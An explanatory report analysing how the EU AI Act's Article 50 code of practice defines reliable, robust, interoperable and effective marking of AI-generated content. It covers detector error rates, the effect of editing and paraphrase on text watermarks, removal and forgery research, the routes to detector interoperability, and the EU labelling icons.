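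An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Anthropic warns that its detector may find a mark in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026). The detector is then right that the watermark is there, but a reader who concludes that a machine wrote the text is wrong. Delbianco and colleagues therefore insist that a test can only establish whether a particular provider's mark is present. A negative result does not show that a human wrote the text, since another company's model may have produced it. Testers need a rule for classifying text that mixes human and AI work before they count errors, and the Code doesn't contain one.

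### When marked texts are rare

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong in about half the cases where it reports a watermark. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 readers' letters, of which 100 carry a particular watermark. The detector finds 95 per cent of marked texts and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 95 of the 100 marked letters, but also 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones. Slightly more than half of the 194 flagged letters are unmarked.

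If 5,000 of the letters were marked, the same detector would flag 4,750 of them correctly and 50 unmarked letters wrongly, so 99 per cent of its reports would be right. The reliability of an individual report depends on the share of marked texts among those checked. That share differs between a newspaper, a school and a court, and the provider cannot know it in advance. OpenAI raised a related concern in 2024, when it explained why it had built a text watermark but not released it. It argued that, at a large enough scale, even a low false positive rate produces many wrongly flagged texts.

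Checking a text with several companies' detectors raises the chance of a false positive. If someone runs a human-written text through 20 independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one reports a mark is about 18 per cent.

If a provider lowered the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent, the newspaper would see about 10 wrong flags beside the 95 correct ones. This requires a higher cutoff, so the detector would miss more marked texts or need longer ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester also needs about 3,000 unmarked texts with no wrong flags, compared with about 300 for a rate below 1 per cent. Showing the lower rate separately for five length bands in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 360,000 texts. The Code sets no minimum sample, so a signatory could report a "low" error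 rate after a test too small to support it.

### An earlier reading of the four words

Choosing the missing threshold is partly a question of values. Thomas Souverain, an AI ethics researcher at the French research centre CEA Paris-Saclay, points out that the balance between false positives and misses reflects a moral choice about which error is more acceptable. In November 2025, *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) tried to turn the four adjectives of Article 50(2) into measurable properties of text watermarks, before the Commission had defined any of them. The table compares that proposal with the definitions that followed in 2026.

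| Legal word | Souverain, November 2025 | Code and Guidelines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Statistical tests can detect the watermark | The solution accurately tells the system's unaltered output from other content |
| Effective | The model's output stays good, and the watermark is easy and cheap to implement | People can use the detector and understand its results |
| Robust | Attackers can neither erase the watermark nor copy it onto other content | Detection stays accurate after ordinary changes and attacks |
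| Interoperable | Developers can compare methods, use them in real operation and combine their information | Detection works across systems, whatever marking technique each provider uses |

Souverain and the Commission define "reliable" in similar ways. Souverain noticed that the word could also mean that a mark survives changes, which would duplicate "robust", and so limited it to statistical detectability. The Commission made the same distinction with the phrase "nominal conditions". Its definition is somewhat broader because it covers telling content apart in all four media, while Souverain's covers finding a signal in text.

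Souverain's reading of "effective" has almost nothing in common with the Code's. Under Souverain's, the 20 million Gemini ratings would be central evidence that SynthID-Text is effective. Under the Code's, they are weak evidence of this, because effectiveness depends on whether people can understand a detection result. They still help show that the watermark is imperceptible, as the Code requires.

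Souverain also rated families of text watermarks as strong, medium or weak on each property except interoperability, for which evidence was lacking, and concluded that no existing approach met all four requirements. The ratings had no numerical pass marks either. An engineer could have used the scheme to decide which properties to measure, but a provider with a 5 per cent false positive rate could not have known from it, or from the Code, whether it had passed.

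## Robust: which marks survive editing and attack

After content leaves the system, people crop pictures, play voice messages into other phones and rewrite sentences, sometimes to remove the mark. Measure 3.3 of the Code covers both ordinary editing and deliberate removal. Signatories undertake that their marking and detection will "maintain intended performance levels under varying conditions", as far as technically feasible.

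The European Commission's final text separates typical processing from malicious behaviour. Sorted by medium, its main examples of typical processing are:

| Kind of change | Pictures and video | Sound | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in place | Noise, filters, recompression, screenshots | Voice enhancement | Swapped words, look-alike characters |
| Changes of position | Mirroring, cropping, scaling, rotation | Pitch shifting, time stretching | Inserted or deleted characters, paraphrase, translation there and back |
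| Detour through the physical world | Print and scan, filming a screen | Playback and re-recording | Print, scan and text recognition |

Detection must also survive local changes, such as blurring the faces in a picture before submitting it to the detector. The drafters list copying, removal, regeneration and modification of marks as malicious behaviour. Each signatory decides which of these threats are plausible for its content.

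Signatories measure robustness with the same metrics as reliability, mainly error rates. For attacks, the Code adds a check of "marking integrity", meaning whether someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where the content came from. This check works for cryptographic signatures, because verification fails if someone alters the record, but not for removal, because the detector has nothing to verify in a picture whose mark is gone. Measuring how often removal succeeds requires a detection rate on content known to have carried a mark.

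The standard for passing is "intended" performance, which the provider defines. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, signatories test against internal ones.

### The strength of the edit decides the result

The drafters acknowledge that how much typical operations distort content depends on their settings, but they don't specify any settings. For example, suppose a watermark survives JPEG compression in 99 of 100 pictures saved at quality 90, but in only 40 of 100 saved at the harsher quality 50 (invented figures). The provider could report the first result and a critic the second, and both would have tested recompression as the Code describes it.

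Measured results for text differ just as widely. *ClockMark* (2026) reports tests of a new text watermark on sets of 500 texts, each 200 tokens long. In one set, the detector found 69.8 per cent of the marked texts after random replacement of 30 per cent of the tokens, and 13.8 per cent after replacement of 50 per cent. The kind of edit also matters, since the detector found 96.2 per cent after deletion of 30 per cent of the tokens, yet the phrase "robust to word changes" could truthfully describe any of these results.

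### How random edits weaken a text watermark

For watermarks like SynthID-Text, the effect of random word replacement follows a simple formula. In "The weather suddenly turned cold", the score of "cold" depends on the four tokens before it. If an editor changes "suddenly" to "abruptly", the detector computes a different seed, and the score of "cold" becomes random even though the word is unchanged. A single replacement can therefore spoil five scores, its own and those of the next four tokens.

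In general, each score depends on the token itself and a window of h tokens before it. Let d be the share of tokens that an editor replaces, each independently of the others. One token stays intact with probability 1 − d, so all h + 1 tokens stay intact with probability

share of signal left = (1 − d)^(h+1)

Delbianco and colleagues simulated this for windows of one, two and four tokens and replacement rates up to 45 per cent, and their results stayed within 0.01 of the formula. With SynthID-Text's window of four, replacing a tenth of the words leaves 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the signal.

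The text must then be much longer to give the same certainty. Delbianco and colleagues derive a sufficient length:

n = (√ln(1/a) + √ln(1/b))² / (2 s² r²)

Here a is the highest acceptable false positive rate, b is the highest acceptable share of missed texts, s is the amount by which the average score of unedited marked text exceeds 0.5, and r is the share of signal left after editing. A one-round tournament can reach an s of at most 0.25, when the model has so many options that two draws almost never agree. At that s, with a and b both set to 1 per cent, detection needs about 147 tokens of unedited text, or about 423 tokens after a 10 per cent edit.

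The required length almost triples, although 59 per cent of the signal is left, because r is squared in the formula. If the detector could identify the intact scores, it could ignore the rest and would need only about 250 tokens. It can't, so the spoiled scores dilute the average. Delbianco and colleagues found that providers who overlook this dilution overstate the tolerable edit rate about twofold. For one simulated text type at 4,000 tokens, a provider using the mistaken rule would certify tolerance to 36 per cent replacement when the true limit was 20 per cent.

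The table gives the formula's results for a window of four, in the best case and for text in which the model always chooses between two equally likely words.

| Tokens replaced | Signal left | Tokens needed, best case | Tokens needed, two even choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 147 | about 590 |
| 5% | 77% | 246 | about 980 |
| 10% | 59% | 423 | about 1,690 |
| 20% | 33% | about 1,370 | about 5,490 |
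| 30% | 17% | about 5,220 | about 20,900 |

These lengths are cautious, like the cutoff formula, so the ratios between the rows are more useful than the lengths themselves. A 400-token text with a tenth of its words replaced holds about as much evidence as an unedited text of 140 tokens. The mark can be hard to detect at such lengths even in unedited text. Nemecek and colleagues tested open-source SynthID-Text with a simple averaging detector at a 1 per cent false positive rate. It detected 39 per cent of marked prose answers at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400.

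Real editors don't replace words at random, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate the damage they do. Rewriting one 40-token passage in a 400-token text spoils only 44 scores, or 11 per cent, where the formula predicts 41 per cent. Synonyms can do more damage than predicted, because the formula treats a replaced token as neutral. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) shows that this is wrong for Gumbel-max, a watermark in which secret random numbers directly determine the winning token. The new word is one that lost under those numbers, so it tends to score lower than a word in unmarked text and subtracts from the signal. A one-round tournament has the same problem. If "cold" and "chilly" were equally likely and the model wrote "cold", an editor who changes it to "chilly" leaves a token with an average score of 0.375, against 0.5 for unmarked text.

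A shorter window would help the mark survive editing better. With a window of one token, a 10 per cent edit leaves 81 per cent of the signal. But short windows repeat more often, and *WeaveMark* (2026) explains that schemes that preserve the model's word probabilities must skip repeated windows and leave those tokens unmarked. Short windows also make the mark easier to imitate. Window length is therefore basic to judging robustness, but Anthropic doesn't disclose it for Claude. Desyatirikov audited Claude in September 2026 using only prompts and responses (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). A published test for the presence of a watermark found none in ten configurations of a model that Anthropic says is marked, and a redesigned test was inconclusive under its own rules.

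### Paraphrase and translation

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) compares three watermarks for diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right. The test used 90 prompts with three responses each and set the detection cutoffs on unmarked text that had gone through the same edits. Random edits to 20 per cent of the tokens did little harm to the paper's own watermark, whose AUROC (the probability that a detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one) stayed above 96 per cent. Paraphrasing replaces most of the wording at once, and after another language model had paraphrased the responses, the detectors found only 2.2 to 8.5 per cent of marked texts at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

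Even then, two of the three watermarks had an AUROC of 67 to 75 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A provider could report this as partial survival, but a newspaper using the detector at a tolerable false positive rate would miss more than nine in ten marked texts. A robustness requirement therefore has to specify the false positive rate as well as the edit the watermark must survive.

The specification must also state which texts the provider uses to calibrate the detector, because a detector in use has no information about how a text has been edited. Delbianco and colleagues calibrated a detector on unedited text, allowing it to wrongly rule out a watermark in 10 per cent of marked texts. On marked texts with 15 per cent of the tokens replaced, it did so in 80 to 99.8 per cent of cases.

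Repeated paraphrasing weakens text watermarks more than a single rewrite does. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested an early watermark on passages of about 300 tokens. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, one round of paraphrasing cut detection from 99.8 per cent to 80.7 or 54.6 per cent, depending on the rewriting model, and five rounds cut it below 20 per cent. In a variant where the attacker could also see the detector's scores, detection fell to 4 per cent. This is in some tension with the Code's requirement of open detectors, although the Code encourages query limits and allows restricted access to detectors for text.

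Newer designs do somewhat better. *ClockMark* stores a 32-bit message in the text, and its detector still recovered 85 per cent of the bits after paraphrase, where guessing would give 50. But *CORE-BREW* (2026), which presents another edit-resistant watermark, acknowledges that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most marks of this type, including its own. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that light editing usually leaves a text watermark detectable, paraphrase weakens it substantially and translation removes it. Anthropic says its watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite.

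The Code nevertheless lists paraphrasing and translation into another language and back as typical processing, alongside cropping an image. Read literally, this requires text watermarks to survive operations that current ones mostly don't, so signatories will have to rely on the feasibility clause. An authority can't easily compare signatories' explanations because existing benchmarks differ in metrics, text lengths, attacks and false positive rates, as Nemecek and colleagues point out.

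### Removal by a determined attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without significantly damaging the content. A weak watermark withstands only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed version is still as good a response to the original prompt.
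- The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a long series of them can lead from the starting point to practically any other good response.

Marked outputs can only be a small share of all good responses, because otherwise the detector would flag a lot of good human work. An attacker who moves randomly from one good response to another for long enough will therefore almost certainly end at an unmarked one. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor a model as strong as the one that generated the output. The proof applies to any medium where its assumptions hold.

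Zhang and colleagues then tried this on three text watermarks. One watermark's average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above the level of unmarked text, just below the usual cutoff for 5 per cent false positives. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the originals only slightly, with averages between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The method also removed two image watermarks with minor loss of quality.

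The theorem doesn't show that removal takes few resources or that ordinary editing achieves it. It also allows the attacker to change the meaning. A student can use a different essay that earns the same grade, but someone spreading a particular false story needs the false claim to survive, which is harder than the task in the proof.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on 270 texts with three watermarks. If small changes could eventually turn a text into any other good response, a heavily altered text should no longer reveal its starting point. The researchers made up to 1,000 successive changes, then asked language models which of two originals each text came from. Between them, the models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests. Automatic judges of quality also did poorly, with the best reaching only 77 per cent on a standard accuracy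 measure against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26 per cent of the time, or about 10 per cent counting only cases where people confirmed that quality had held up.

That is good evidence that the general-purpose attack was inefficient in 2025, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. A text can lose its watermark and still resemble the original closely enough for a language model to match the two. Quality judges will presumably improve, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. The experiment also excludes attackers who have a model as good as the watermarked one, since they could write an unmarked text from scratch.

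*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves a related theorem for pictures. No watermark can combine four properties: unmarked pictures pass as unmarked, the detector finds marked ones, nobody without the key can tell marked from unmarked, and the mark survives every change that preserves quality. The last requirement is extreme, and a provider can replace it with a list of specific changes its mark must survive. Zhang and colleagues' result also allows this, because it doesn't rule out weak watermarks. The Code's list of typical processing could define a weak watermark if it specified strengths and pass marks. No test could honestly confirm a promise to withstand all removal.

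### Detecting text that has no mark

The other well-known impossibility result is about telling machine text from human text in general. Sadasivan and colleagues consider two distributions, one for the texts that a model produces and one for the texts that people write. The total variation distance between them, TV, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. For any detector,

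AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, even the best possible detector reaches an AUROC of only 0.68. To catch 90 per cent of machine texts with 1 per cent false positives, the distance must be at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models come closer to human writing, which would make detection harder over time. They support this with small artificial examples and estimates for versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and acknowledge that nobody can measure the true distance precisely.

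The formula is uncontroversial, but it constrains watermarks less than people often suppose. Sadasivan and colleagues note that a watermark can push the model's texts far from human ones, so the bound can be close to 1 for marked text. Paraphrasing then reduces that distance. The result mainly limits forensic detection, which the Code treats as optional.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector rarely has to decide from a single sample. With many texts from the same source, the distance between the combined human and machine distributions grows towards 1, however small it is for one text, unless the two are identical. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for one text, so halving TV quadruples the number. This works for a social media account with hundreds of posts but does little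 for a teacher with one essay. The proof also assumes that all the samples come from one source, either human or machine.

Janga and Zhan found that such detectors do badly on short texts, and *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports similar failures at 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT detected 32 per cent of machine-written texts instead of 72, and RADAR flagged 61 per cent of human-written texts as machine-written.

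### Copied and forged marks

An attacker may also want to add a mark, which Souverain describes as the mirror image of removal. A forged mark could make a company appear responsible for hateful text, or discredit a genuine photograph by making it appear AI-generated.

Sadasivan and colleagues forged a watermark that used a window of one token. From a large sample of the model's output, they learned which of 181 common words the key favoured, then built a tool that helped people write text the detector took for marked. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8 to 1.3 per cent, meaning it almost always scored the forgeries above genuinely marked text. SynthID-Text's window of four tokens makes it fragile under editing, but should also make it harder to forge because there are far more combinations to learn.

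Logs are open to a different kind of forgery. If a provider stores its system's outputs and flags anything similar, someone can have the model paraphrase a student's essay, and the provider will then flag the student's original. Sadasivan and colleagues fooled such a detector every time.

Signed metadata resists copying well, because the hash in a manifest won't match a different picture. A simple watermark isn't tied to its content in this way. A detector for SynthID-Text also needs the secret key, and anyone who has the key can mark any text. The Code's options for providing a detector include publishing software and running an online service. Publishing software that contains the key would let others forge the mark, while an online service keeps the key private.

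*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) defines a watermark as unforgeable if an attacker who has the public detection key and can request any number of marked items still can't produce a new one. Edited versions of items the provider marked don't count as new. The paper proves that such a watermark can be built from three parts: a digital signature, a compact description of the content that stays the same after edits, and an ordinary watermark with enough room to carry both. Fitting both into a short text is difficult. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, while *ClockMark* stores a 32-bit message in 200 tokens.

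## Interoperable: checking content without trying every company's detector

A person who sees a suspicious picture rarely knows which company's system might have made it. A detector for one company's watermark helps her only if she guesses the right company. The European Commission's Guidelines therefore define interoperability as the ability of different marking and detection solutions to work together across systems and actors, so that people can detect AI content whichever technique its provider used.

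This definition describes a result and leaves the means open. Companies could share three different things:

- A mark format: all providers mark content in the same way, so one program can read every mark.
- A query method: each provider keeps its own mark and detector, but all the detectors accept the same kind of request and return the same kind of answer.
- A detector: one service looks for the marks of many providers.

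Two companies can use the same watermark even if one company's detector doesn't recognise the other's images. Since May 2026, OpenAI has put Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark into the images its tools generate, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google's public detector recognises those images. OpenAI's verification tool looks only for OpenAI's own signals, and OpenAI warns developers that a negative result doesn't rule out another company's model. OpenAI's tool can therefore return "not detected" for an image from Google's Gemini that carries a SynthID watermark.

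### Why metadata has open standards and watermarks do not

Checking signed metadata requires only a public key, so C2PA can publish its whole specification without helping forgers, and any validator can read any signer's manifest. For this reason, the Code has required signatories to use established metadata standards since the marking duty began.

A SynthID detector, by contrast, needs the secret key. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) points out that anyone with a leaked key can remove the mark as well as forge it, because they can work out the smallest set of changes that erases it. After a leak, the detector's results are weak evidence of origin, because unmarked text may still come from the company's system and marked text may come from a person.

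The Commission's long-term aim conflicts with this secrecy. In the Guidelines, it prefers public, industry-standard detection that any third party can build and that ideally runs on the user's own device, where a skilled user could extract a secret key. The Code, however, requires signatories to protect access to a detector where uncontrolled access could compromise their marks. A watermark that anyone can check and nobody can forge would satisfy both demands, but the known construction does not fit in a short text.

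Even if the key stays on a server, attackers can test their edits against the detector. Daily query limits slow this down, but they also slow a fact-checker who has thousands of pictures to check. The Code addresses this by giving newsrooms, researchers and authorities free access without volume limits, while letting signatories cap everyone else's queries.

### Fifty detectors and one unmarked letter

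Hof imagines a hundred companies running the same freely downloadable language model. The software adds the watermark while the model runs, so each company marks its output with its own key, and a reader would have to consult a hundred detectors. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, confirms that anyone checking for watermarks currently has to try each system.

Software could do this automatically, but the errors accumulate, as in the earlier example of 20 detectors. For k independent detectors with a false positive rate of p each, the chance of at least one wrong flag is

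1 − (1 − p)^k

If 50 independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent is realistic for text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's text detector aims for 1 per cent false positives and catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages.

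| Detectors | Wrongly flagged, 1% each | Wrongly flagged, 0.1% each | Rate each detector needs for 1% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 190 | 85% | 17% | 0.005% |

The last row uses the approximate number of signatories that Nemecek and colleagues give for the Code. The real number of detectors will be lower, since many signatories will rely on the same third-party tool. Even 50 detectors would flag about 3,900 of the newspaper's 9,900 unmarked readers' letters, compared with 99 with a single detector.

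The calculation assumes that the detectors err independently, but repetitive text can mislead several of them at once. Fewer items would then be flagged in total, though two or three detectors would wrongly agree on some of them, which looks convincing.

Stricter cutoffs would solve the problem, but watermarks would then need longer texts. To keep the overall rate at 1 per cent, each of the 50 detectors needs a rate of about 0.02 per cent. By the length formula used earlier for edited text, this raises the shortest text that a one-round watermark can reliably mark from 147 to about 205 tokens, even in the best case. The cutoffs have to be set jointly, because a company setting its own doesn't know how many other detectors a reader will consult and so has no reason to accept this longer minimum.

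Image watermark detectors can use stricter cutoffs. DeepMind's researchers reported that one SynthID variant found 99.72 per cent of marked images after worst-case changes, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Checking against fifty detectors with that false positive rate would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of unmarked images.

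### Four routes by February 2027

Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. The Code attributes the delay to a lack of standards or best practices for anything except signed metadata. Until then, signatories must publish how others can access their detectors and build them into their own tools. The Guidelines set no such date and expect providers' own detectors to work together from the start. Authorities will presumably accept that interoperability was not yet feasible, but providers that have not signed the Code have no agreed timetable to rely on.

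By the deadline, signatories must adopt at least one of four solutions: a standard query interface, a publicly readable signpost, a shared detector, or something comparable.

A standard query interface is a common format for sending content to a detector and reading the result. A browser could then use the same code to send a picture to every signatory's detector. Each company keeps its key on its own servers, and a small company can join by adding one connection point. But every detector still has to run, so false positives accumulate as in the table unless the standard also sets the cutoffs. Google says people make 1 million verification requests a day with its tools, and passing each one on to 190 detectors would mean 190 million checks a day. A journalist checking a leaked photograph would also be sending it to 190 companies. The Code requires them to delete it right after the check,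 but she has to trust all of them to do so. Attackers could also use one program to test an edited picture against all the detectors.

A signpost is an additional, publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. Eight bits are enough to distinguish 256 providers. The checker reads the signpost with free software and then runs one secret detector, so the number of providers hardly affects the false positive rate. Forging a signpost on a genuine photograph achieves little, because the detector it points to will find no secret watermark. Removing or changing a signpost is more useful to an attacker. If someone replaces company A's signpost with company B's, a checker who consults only B will miss A's watermark. If the signpost is removed, the checker has to try every detector.

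Signposts also take up space, and the Code prohibits interoperability solutions that weaken the content's other watermarks. Weakening them is hardest to avoid in text. If a signpost kept 85 per cent of its bits after paraphrase, as *ClockMark*'s message did, all eight bits would survive in only about 27 per cent of texts, unless the design used extra bits to correct errors. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the Code's second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video. The final version made it optional, so many marked files may have no signpost.

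Signatories can also form a consortium and run a shared detector. The user uploads a file once and gets one result, and the operator knows how many marks it is checking for, so it can set the cutoffs for all of them together. In 2025, Souverain imagined a similar detector for all language models registered on the European market, which auditors could use to check compliance. The difficulty is where to keep the keys. If the operator holds them all, one break-in compromises every member's watermark. If it forwards each file to the members' own servers, it has the same traffic and privacy problems as a query interface. The members also have to agree on costs, admission and trade secrets. The Code requires them to admit any other signatory, including small firms, and to make the service work with other detection solutions.

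The last option is any other solution that achieves "comparable" interoperability between signatories. This leaves room for new designs, but the drafters don't say how to measure comparability, so a company that chooses this option won't know whether it has complied until an authority reviews its solution.

If signatories choose different routes, a checker would need software that handles all of them. The drafters anticipated part of this problem by asking for query-based checkers that can also read signposts. That combination looks the most promising because the signpost keeps the number of checks low in ordinary cases, and the query interface covers files that have lost their signpost.

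The deadline is the only figure in Measure 3.4. A testable version could have someone try to trace 1,000 marked items from 20 signatories, with the metadata removed and the sources undisclosed. The test would measure the share of items traced to the right provider and the false positive rate of the whole search on unmarked items. The Code requires neither measurement, so a signatory could meet the deadline with an interface that hardly any checker uses. Nemecek and colleagues make a related criticism of the law itself, that Article 50 doesn't require detection through any interface outside the companies' control.

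### What companies had built by December 2026

Several companies opened public detectors in 2026. The table draws on an overview by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) and on the companies' later announcements.

| Public tool | Marks it reads | Whose content it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID in images, video and audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao |
| OpenAI's verification tool | SynthID in images and audio, signed metadata in images | OpenAI |
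| Meta's detector | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Meta |
| TikTok's detector (preview) | Signed metadata and invisible watermarks | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance products |

Google's portal is the closest to a shared detector. Google opened it to everyone in early October 2026, and *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a standalone platform for content from Google and its industry partners. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that it will soon cover Apple's models. But adopting the SynthID watermark doesn't immediately bring a company into the portal. *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (InfoQ, 2026) named the voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter in May, but ElevenLabs was not among the portal's four companies in October.

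The portal differs from the shared detector in the Code because one company runs it, and others take part by adopting that company's watermark. A picture made with Meta's tools will get a negative result there. The portal's terms also ban bulk checking by software, so a newsroom can't build it into an automatic search. Google has a separate interface for software queries, but in May it was available only to selected partners such as Shutterstock and Canva. That interface also relies on statistical traces in the pixels, so it is partly a forensic detector.

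Text is further behind, and none of the four tools accepts it. OpenAI calls its text system textGrain, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. OpenAI will give researchers access to its text detector first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). A teacher who suspects that an essay is AI-generated therefore has no single place to check it for the marks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

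Standards work has advanced furthest where watermarks connect to signed metadata. Digimarc, a watermarking company that co-chairs C2PA's task force on the subject, notes that version 2.1 of the C2PA specification made watermarks part of the standard. Later additions define how independent companies can look up each other's stored records. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a demonstration by Adobe and Digimarc, which use different watermarks. A single browser extension recognised both, fetched the matching record and displayed the picture's history. The companies share only the lookup and the record format, and this arrangement could plausibly count as a comparable solution under the Code. However, the demonstration involved only two companies, and an extension would need a way to read every other watermark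 it was meant to cover.

The Code's drafters want standards for both watermarking techniques and detector interfaces. OpenAI backed the Code in June, but its *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that interoperability still needs significant work across the industry. In early December, two months before the deadline, no group of signatories appeared to have opened a jointly run detector.

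## Effective and clear: requirements that are tested on people

A detector can give a correct answer that its user misunderstands. OpenAI's verification tool, for example, looks only for OpenAI's own signals. A teacher who checks a picture with it and gets a negative result might conclude that a photographer took the picture. The tool's result would be correct, so its error rate would not include the teacher's mistake.

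Three terms in Article 50 depend on what people notice and understand. Providers must make their marking solutions "effective" (paragraph 2). Providers and deployers must inform people in a "clear and distinguishable" manner (paragraph 5). Chatbot providers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is "obvious" (paragraph 1).

### "Effective" without a number

The European Commission's Guidelines define effectiveness as the ability to detect a provider's marks and so enable people to distinguish its AI output. Measure 3.1 of the Code is narrower and treats a solution as effective "when natural persons can access and understand the meaning of the detection results". The drafters state that this measure has no quantitative metric and requires "a user-based assessment" of the detector instead. The most obvious method, a panel study of how well people understand the results,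 is optional. A signatory could presumably meet the requirement with a dozen volunteers or a review of user complaints.

A provider could easily test whether people understand detection results by showing 200 of them four results (mark found, no mark found, metadata altered, no verdict possible) and asking what each one means for the image. Anyone who takes "no mark found" to mean that a person made the image has misunderstood. The share of correct answers would give a measurable score, though the Code doesn't require one. For free-form text, the panel would consist of journalists, teachers and fact-checkers, since signatories may for now restrict those detectors to verified experts. Most readers can't access these results, so the Code's definition of "effective" is met only for a small group.

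The Commission's broader definition would justify a stricter test, in which people use the detector to sort marked pictures from unmarked ones. This would count both the detector's errors and the users'. If a detector finds 95 per cent of marked pictures and 80 per cent of users interpret the result correctly, users reach the right conclusion in only about 76 per cent of checks on marked pictures.

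### What deployers must show

According to the European Commission, information is clear if people can notice, understand and access it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from its surroundings. A notice fails if people easily miss it under normal conditions, for example because it is in a manual or the terms of use.

The Code's second section applies these words to deployers, who must label two kinds of content. One is deep fakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The other is AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission offers free icons for the purpose, and signatories can use those or an equivalent label. The main rules are:

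| Medium | Form | Place and time | Left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The capitals "AI", both letters equally high | On the image, clear of other overlays, for instance top right | Size, colour, exact contrast |
| Video | The same | At the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals | Seconds on screen, length of intervals |
| Text | The same | At the top, near the headline or in an opening colophon | Size and exact position |
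| Audio only | A short spoken disclaimer in plain language, in the language of the content or in English | At the start, after interruptions, and on a screen if there is one | Wording, length, intervals |

Audio deployers may use a recognisable tone instead of a spoken disclaimer if they also explain the tone to the public. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical have lighter disclosure requirements, and a cinema can put the disclosure on the ticket. A company that shows a deep fake only to its own staff for training can put the notice in the room or the software, as long as staff see it before the deep fake.

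An inspector can check much of this by looking at the content, but other rules have to be tested on viewers. The label must stay visible for long enough that people notice it "under normal exposure conditions", and they must recognise it without clicking or concentrating. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), a guide for web designers, concludes that a label that flashes up for a second doesn't comply. That reading is sensible, but the Code sets no minimum duration, so a deployer whose label stays for three seconds can't tell from the text whether that is enough. Unlike China's rules, the Code also sets no minimum size. It doesn't require every label to meet the 4.5 to 1 contrast ratio used in web accessibility, although a white label at half opacity on mid-grey reaches only about 2.4 to 1.

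### The user tests of the EU icons

The European Commission had three icons tested on people in several member states: "AI" alone, "AI generated" and "AI modified". The tests measured whether people noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icons, and how authentic the content seemed. All the designs did well on noticeability, but those with a text label such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity, and participants said the words reduced ambiguity.

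The Code gives no sample size, list of countries or scores. The Commission has promised to publish the findings and method, but the full study did not appear to be public in early December 2026. Without scores, "significantly better" only ranks the designs. If 40 per cent of people understood one icon and 55 per cent understood another, the second would be significantly better in a large sample, but almost half of the people shown it would still not understand it.

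The list of countries matters because the icon uses the English abbreviation, "AI". French, Spanish and Italian speakers write "IA", and German speakers often write "KI". The Code allows a national version only where a country's language law rules out the English one.

The Code also makes the clearer design optional. It requires signatories to show the letters "AI" but only encourages them to add "generated" or "modified". PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports a possible reason from the law firm Bird & Bird: the word "generated" suggests that no human author was involved, which could weaken a deployer's claim to copyright.

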